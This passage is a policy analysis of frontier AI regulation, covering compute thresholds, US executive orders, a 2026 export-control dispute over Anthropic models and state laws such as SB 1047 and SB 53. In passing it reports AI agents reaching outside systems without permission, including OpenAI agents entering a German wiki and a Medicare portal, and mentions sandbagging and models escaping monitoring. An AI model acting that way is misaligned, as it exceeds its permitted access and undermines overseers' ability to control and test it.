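Some strong models fell below the American threshold, while rising investment pushed more and more ordinary models over both the American and EU thresholds. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's researchers had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and they projected that about ten would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 by 2026. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made similar forecasts and added a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

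| Line | Forecast | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI, 2030 | More than 200 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Kumar and Manning, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 a year |

These forecasts rest on public estimates of compute, so if Kaplan is right about Claude and the estimates for other companies have the same error, the true numbers are lower. The trend would probably still hold. Epoch AI concludes that any regulator using a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

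Raising the compute threshold exempts more ordinary models, but also more of the efficient models that can do harm. Lowering it covers those models along with many start-ups. No single threshold fixes both errors, because higher spending pushes ordinary models above it while greater efficiency lets harmful ones stay below. A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the number of regulated models steady, but a model that can break into company networks doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one. Developers would also have to know the size of a rival's largest run, which the rival may keep secret.

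The dispute continues in Washington, where in October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Sacks said Anthropic had written the bill and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he repeated the criticism on November 30, and puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's article showed that some leading models were trained with less than ten times the threshold and may not have exceeded it. Sacks may still be right about how many start-ups the bill would eventually cover, but 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than the criticism implied.

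### A first filter that officials were supposed to revise

Supporters of the threshold can fairly answer much of this by saying that they never presented compute as a measure of danger. Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10^26 only tentatively. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended using compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, beginning with notification and followed by evaluations and risk assessments. The precautions a developer had to take would depend on the results of that scrutiny, not on compute. The paper also advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed.

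The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and set a threshold of 10^26 to apply until then. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have made a state agency responsible for the definition from 2027, with the original numbers in force until the agency adopted new ones. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation.

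California's SB 53 is harder to change. An earlier version let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition, but the legislature removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, starting by January 1, 2027. By then the compute threshold will be more than three years old, counting from the executive order. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, whether it is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are sensible, but they all favour keeping compute as the measure, even where it no longer identifies the right models.

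The defence also works better for the EU's threshold than for the American one. A first filter can safely catch some harmless models, because a closer look will clear them, but it mustn't miss many dangerous ones, because nobody checks those again. The American threshold, at five times the training compute of the best existing model, made sense for a burdensome rule such as licensing. For a duty to report to the government, the EU's 10^25 would have been a better choice, since an unnecessary report is a small burden on a company.

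### Revenue, companies and official designation

SB 53 already uses revenue as a second test. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure that legislators raised from $100 million. The revenue test protects small companies more directly than compute does, and accountants can check it. But it applies on top of the compute threshold, so it can only exempt companies and can't cover a dangerous model below that threshold. It also lags, because a well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it sells anything, and the law looks at revenue from the previous calendar year.

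Michigan's HB 4668 uses spending instead of compute. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Because developers spend money before they earn any, this test would cover a laboratory with nothing to sell. But a fixed spending threshold goes out of date, much as a fixed compute threshold does. If training costs fall at the rate CNAS estimated, a capability that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $100,000 in five years.

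A broader approach is to regulate the company and everything it does with advanced AI, rather than each model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists signs of a large AI company, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, and more than 500 AI staff. After the events of 2026, company rules have an advantage because they can cover unreleased models, agents in testing and the computing done when a model is used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes one such rule, under which companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Compute is still useful here, even though it reveals less than it used to about any one model,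 because it is, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Company size is a poor sign of danger. A big company may build only harmless products, while a small one may distil a dangerous model or release an open one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was sceptical of general tests of company size for similar reasons, and preferred compute in combination with other measures. In November 2026 California's advisers recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would cover the small companies a size test misses, but it gives up the protection for small developers that had made compute attractive.

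Officials could also designate models one by one, based on tests and other evidence. The European Commission already has this power for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but designation usually comes after the model exists and perhaps after users have copied it. It requires officials who can judge the evidence, and companies will contest their decisions. A government could also use the power to favour some firms over others, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can distort the tests. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's answer is to combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors, and to give independent evaluators access to the company's internal work. This would probably identify dangerous models better than compute does,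 but developers would not know before training starts whether a law will apply.

### Was the number wrong, or the idea?

A legislature that chose a threshold of 10^25 in late 2025 would probably have covered many of the Claude models that 10^26 missed. Part of the failure was therefore a badly chosen number, which makes the rule look premature more than mis-aimed. But any new number starts to go out of date immediately. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, reaching the same capability takes a tenth of the compute after 15 months, and most legislatures take longer than that to amend a law. Supporters knew in 2023 that algorithms were improving, and the safest proposals gave someone the power to change the threshold. The greater fault lay with legislators who put a fixed number in a statute and kept that power for themselves.

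The idea of a training-compute threshold is itself partly at fault. Moving the threshold cannot account for distillation or for computation at the time of use, because both give a model abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. Compute was a reasonable way to decide who should report to the government in 2023, but it was never precise enough to decide who needs a licence. By 2026 it could not reliably identify the most capable models.

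This supports the view that the American trigger was mis-aimed and, more weakly, that the European one was too. It does not establish how much harm followed. Nobody has publicly identified a dangerous model that escaped scrutiny because its developer stayed under a compute threshold. A better compute threshold also would not have brought the behaviour of OpenAI's agents under most American reporting duties, because the harm was too small.

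## Executive Order 14110: what it did, its rescission and what replaced it

Executive Order 14110 and its threshold of 10^26 FLOP lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asked developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Any judgment of the first order depends on what agencies did while it was in force and how much of that work remained when Trump signed the second.

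### How the order worked

In an executive order, the president can tell federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them, but can't create new ones. Biden therefore needed an existing statute for every duty he placed on companies. For AI developers he chose the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence.

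The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies training a model above the threshold, or planning to, had to describe the work and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, though real training never reaches a cluster's theoretical maximum.

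The order's requirements did not amount to licensing. Wilfully refusing to supply information under the Defense Production Act is a crime punishable by a small fine or up to a year in prison. But a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model, because the order set no test that a model had to pass.

Most of the order assigned tasks to agencies. Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used the companies' machines to train large models. Other parts dealt with civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy.

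### What agencies had done by January 2025

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report. The government did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how useful they were. By public estimates, no model released while the order was in force had used 10^26 FLOP, so the reports must mostly have concerned training that companies had planned or begun.

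In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter, but when Trump took office it had finished neither that rule nor the one on foreign cloud customers. NIST did publish guidance on generative AI and on secure development in July 2024. Commerce also set up a safety institute inside NIST, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The order had not required those agreements.

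Trump's rescission immediately ended the reporting duty and the mandate for any unfinished tasks. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review all agency actions taken under the old order and to revise or withdraw any that conflicted with the new policy. NIST's guidance stayed available, and the institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions "nearly two years" of work with the US government on testing models before release. Counting back from June 2026 puts the start of that work in the second half of 2024, and it continued after the rescission.

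The compulsory part of Biden's policy therefore ended in a day, but the voluntary testing continued. Developers had their own reasons to continue it whoever was president, such as access to government expertise on weapons.

### Why an order is fast to make and fast to undo

Biden could act within six months of Altman's Senate testimony because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. The next president can cancel it without a vote too. A finished regulation is harder to remove, since an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. If Commerce had completed its reporting rule in 2024, companies might have had to keep reporting for a while after the order ended.

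It might not have done so for long. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights under export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the new administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. A statute would have been harder to undo, but Congress had passed nothing comparable, so the only realistic federal rule in 2023 was a fragile one.

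Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 before anyone had published evidence on whether the reports it required helped. An executive order looks like a good early rule by Collingridge's standard because it is easy to correct, but the worked example assumed that lawmakers correct a rule once they learn that it is badly aimed. The order was also vulnerable because it combined a narrow reporting duty with contested policies on discrimination and work, so a president who objected to those policies had no strong reason to keep the rest. The Mercatus Center thought that concern about such broader "societal harms" had driven the order.

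### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also called for a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan treated AI mainly as a race that the United States had to win, and recommended more than 90 federal actions, many of them meant to cut regulation or speed up the building of data centres. But it also called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

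That request deserves more attention than it got. The administration made it nine months before Mythos Preview. It had already cancelled Biden's order and would later sign *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order against state AI laws. The administration had rejected compulsory rules for developers, but not government testing.

### Mythos and the order that Trump did not sign

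Within a month of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order, with a formal government review of new models as one option. According to the passages quoted in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), some officials wanted the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence to oversee the review.

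The White House planned a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on May 21 and abandoned it that day. Trump said he wanted to avoid anything that would "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with outside partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

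Accounts differ on how strict the draft was. The Next Web described 90 days of mandatory testing. BGR compared the draft with the order Trump signed and found only two notable differences. The signed order had a shorter window and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. If BGR is right, the May draft was also voluntary, and the dispute was more about the length of the window than about whether to make testing mandatory.

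### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the shorter version without a ceremony on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day window comes before this limited release, not before public release as many news reports said.

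The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) took this and the shorter window as a sign that officials wanted to see what developers were building without having to approve it. This approach resembles the second building block in the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, except that they wanted disclosure to be mandatory.

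The new order improves on the old one in one respect: it relies on measured ability instead of training compute, so an efficient model that can break into networks would be covered even if its developer used far less than 10^26 FLOP. But its secrecy means that a developer can't work out in advance whether the threshold applies, although it may ask, and outsiders can't check the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria. The benchmark also measures only cyber capability, so the order wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons.

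The larger weakness is that developers can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major companies stay out, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on agencies' existing funds. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, judged that the order provided the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

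Other parts do not depend on developers volunteering their models. The Treasury had 30 days to work with industry to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates the fixes, and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools. The attacks of autumn 2026 used old flaws and cheap models, so these measures were probably more relevant to them than the review was.

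### The export-control directive of June 12

A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, this was the first time the administration had ordered a company to restrict access to an AI model.

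The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

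Anthropic later ran tests and reported that much weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic's account of CAISI's view is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that prompted the letter.

Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible, but other lawyers had more doubts. The letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had concluded in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed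 a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. The Harvard Law Review called it odd to base a ban on all foreign nationals on a rule about particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

The dispute ended before a court could rule on these questions. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised government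 testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them and a large allocation of computing power. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said OpenAI did not consider the process quite optimal.

One developer needed a licence ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing. This was legally consistent, because the disclaimer covers only that section of the order and does not affect other statutes. But it changed what "voluntary" review meant, because a company deciding whether to offer its next model now knew that Commerce might restrict the model within days of release, on grounds that the letter to Anthropic had not explained in detail.

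Biden's order would not have prevented the confrontation even if it had still been in force. Officials would have had a right to see Anthropic's test results, assuming the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but they could not have stopped the release, a gap that Anderljung and Korinek pointed out in 2024. The order's definition would also have settled one disputed point against Anthropic, because it covered dangerous models even if the developer had added safeguards, so Fable and Mythos would have counted as equally dangerous.

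The episode produced some agreement about the remedy. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein argued that if Washington was going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress had to write the standards. A statutory power to block releases is close to licensing, the part of the 2023 proposals that critics had attacked most. The administration had now used a rougher form of this power, without any of the procedural protections that a bill based on the white paper could have included.

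### The accord of September 29

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission. On September 29, Trump signed a two-page voluntary accord at the White House with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's terms. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

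Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord creates no legal duty, though it says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. The companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of these steps. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

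The accord is weak, but it is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks, and it asks companies to ensure that their own models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. No earlier federal measure of Trump's second term had emphasized that danger as much. A serious outside audit of internal testing might have found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki in less than two months, but the companies hire the auditors and so decide how serious the audits will be.

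Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which is easy to confuse with the accord because both use the phrase "super intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" and does not change what developers must do.

| | EO 14110 (2023) | EO 14409 (June 2026) | Accord (September 2026) |
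|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers training models above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Developers of models that the NSA designates on a classified cyber benchmark | The six companies that signed |
| What it asks for | Reports on training, security and test results | Up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | Internal controls, internal checks, an outside auditor, a board committee |
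| Does it bind? | Yes, as to reports | No | "Morally", in Trump's word |
| Who tests | The developer | The government | The company and its outside auditor |
| If a company refuses | Penalties for not reporting, but no power to stop a release | No penalty in the order; Commerce may try export controls | No legal penalty |

### Rebuilt in haste, or moved by a visible danger?

Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued on May 5 that the administration had scrapped Biden's policy without understanding it and was now recreating it in a "much sloppier, worse version". After Trump signed the June order, PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) similarly said that policy had come full circle in 17 months. The rival reading is that Mythos frightened officials into acting, and that they would have done much the same if nothing had been written about frontier AI in 2023.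 Both readings fit the sequence of events, so deciding between them depends on what the government lost in January 2025 and what it used in 2026.

Masnick is partly wrong about what was lost. He describes the Biden policy as voluntary testing with no enforcement, but omits the reporting duty, which Trump abolished and neither the June order nor the accord has restored. The government testing before release that appeared to return in 2026 had never stopped. Masnick was also judging a plan for formal review that Trump then dropped.

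The charge of haste is better supported. The White House abandoned a signing on the day it was scheduled, and Commerce then imposed a worldwide restriction that it lifted 18 days later. The charge of sloppiness is also better supported, at least for the June 12 letter, which stretched a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to cover every foreigner using a chatbot.

The timing favours the rival reading, that the order was a response to Mythos. Trump signed no order on testing frontier models for more than a year after the rescission, then signed one within eight weeks of Mythos. The order's content also fits this reading, since the benchmark covers only hacking and the NSA makes the decision. If the institutions of 2023 had been driving the policy, CAISI would probably have led it from the start, but Commerce, which houses CAISI, joined the consultation only after the May draft.

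The claim that the earlier work made little difference is harder to support. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That may be true of presidential orders, but the Action Plan had assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models in July 2025, before Mythos had raised any alarm. The 2024 agreements were still in place, and CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards during the dispute. Anthropic has an interest in praising this cooperation, but the Congressional Research Service also describes the agreements and says that some tasks in the June order resemble those in Biden's.

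A supporter of the rival reading can answer that the NSA has plenty of skilled hackers and that Anthropic would have cooperated anyway, which is a good answer for cyberattacks. The best test would be whether the NSA built its benchmark on CAISI's tests or started afresh, but the benchmark is secret. On the public evidence, Mythos explains when the government acted and why it concentrated on hacking, while the work of 2023 and 2024 spared it from having to find testers and build working relationships during the crisis.

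The administration that rescinded Biden's order later asked developers for early access to their models, which counts against calling that part of the 2023 programme premature. It is weaker evidence for the order itself, because Biden had required companies to report on their own tests, while the access that lasted came from voluntary agreements. Washington kept compulsory reporting for about a year, published nothing from it and has not brought it back, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

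## From SB 1047 to the state laws of 2025 and 2026

Congress passed no law on frontier AI, but California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The governor vetoed it. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted milder laws that share many provisions with SB 1047. If SB 1047 came too early, we would expect it to have made the later laws weaker or harder to pass.

### What SB 1047 would have required

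State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned (further-trained) versions of them.

Before training a model, a developer had to set up protections against its theft and be able to promptly shut down its training and every copy the developer controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and hazardous details removed, and put senior staff in charge of following it.

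Before releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by a loosely supervised model, as well as other similarly serious harms. The bill applied a version of the uplift test by excluding harm caused by information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. If the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

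The bill left the first judgment to the developer and let the state's Attorney General sue if the developer failed to take reasonable care. This was not licensing, because no official had to approve a model, but it went further than Biden's order, which gave officials no way to stop a release.

To help the state check on developers, the bill would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, send the Attorney General a compliance statement signed by a top executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have legally protected employees who raised concerns with the state. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered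 model.

For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages. These penalties and the audits would not have started until January 1, 2026.

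### The votes and the veto

The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did some current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Many in Silicon Valley opposed it, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). OpenAI's chief executive had asked the US Senate for AI licensing sixteen months before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

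Opposition grew as the bill advanced. The state Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June and late August. In August legislators dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with the more familiar duty to take reasonable care. They also narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Even so, the final votes were closer than the first, at 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

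Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. Second, it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

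Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be justified. He did not specifically criticise the shutdown duty, the audits or the penalties.

Newsom's first objection has held up, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations. But a year after the veto, he signed a law with the same compute threshold and a revenue test that limits its strictest duties to large companies. Public estimates cited by CSIS put only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above the threshold by May 2026. The law also applies regardless of whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. The veto message is therefore a poor guide to what changed, because the later law kept the compute threshold, which Newsom had attacked most,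 and dropped several features that he had not mentioned.

### Three milder laws

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on what should come next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, released in June 2025, recommended transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the resulting law, traces the law's logic to that report. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues favoured.

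In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, a narrower bill, to include transparency duties for frontier developers. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and risk assessments and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Its largest penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model. Legislators added an outside audit requirement in July but removed it before the final vote, so developers must instead disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

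New York's RAISE Act was at first much closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That ban was gone by the time Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill in December and the agreed amendments had followed. At various stages the bill also lost its audits and whistleblower protections and adopted SB 53's definition of which developers to cover. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

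Illinois reversed part of this trend with SB 315, which closely follows the other two laws but requires yearly audits by an independent third party. Legislators announced the bill's frontier provisions on May 13, 2026, and the state Senate passed it eight days later by 52 votes to 5, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and stops Illinois cities from writing their own AI rules. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

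| SB 1047 provision | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Incident reports to the state | Kept, usually slower | Kept, 72 hours | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Yearly outside audit | Dropped; disclose if used | Dropped; disclose if used | Kept |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
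| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Duties for computing clusters | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| State can sue for damages | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Dropping the shutdown duty, which critics called a kill switch, was the most visible change but probably not the most important. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually turn it off already, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The duty would have mattered more for agents that had escaped a developer's control, but it did not cover copies outside that control.

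The loss of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk is bigger. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, and CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to. Under SB 1047, California could have sued a less cautious developer if its model crossed the compute threshold. Lawsuits take time, so officials would still have had to learn of the danger early.

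SB 1047's lost definition of a safety incident would also have been useful in 2026, because it included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That is closer to what OpenAI's agents did than SB 53's main tests, which are death, injury or deception of the developer. OpenAI could have argued that entering a Medicare statistics portal did not increase the risk of mass casualties. If that argument had failed, OpenAI would have had to tell California within 72 hours of discovering the breach, far sooner than it told Australia.

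The milder approach has won over some people who would have disliked the stricter one. A commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, compared an early version of RAISE with SB 1047 and argued that the real biological danger lay in access to materials, not in AI systems. In October 2026, AEI published *Regulating the Frontier*, in which a different author, John Bailey, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. He argued that transparency laws hold developers to safety commitments without requiring legislators to predict the technology.

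That is an advantage, but a law built on a company's own commitments can only be as strong as those commitments and the checks on them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to develop its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without compulsory audits, SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Illinois's audits will partly make up for this, because the same few companies operate in both states, but the audits mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

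### The contest over preemption

Congress can preempt state laws on frontier AI, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. This gave opponents a second chance to stop them. Some supporters of regulation also wanted one national law, so the argument has been over what states would get in return for giving up their own rules.

Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without setting a national standard. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz offered a compromise that would have let states keep protecting children and online privacy, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1 on July 1. House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill that autumn but dropped the idea, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

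President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. An order cannot repeal state laws, but this one set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

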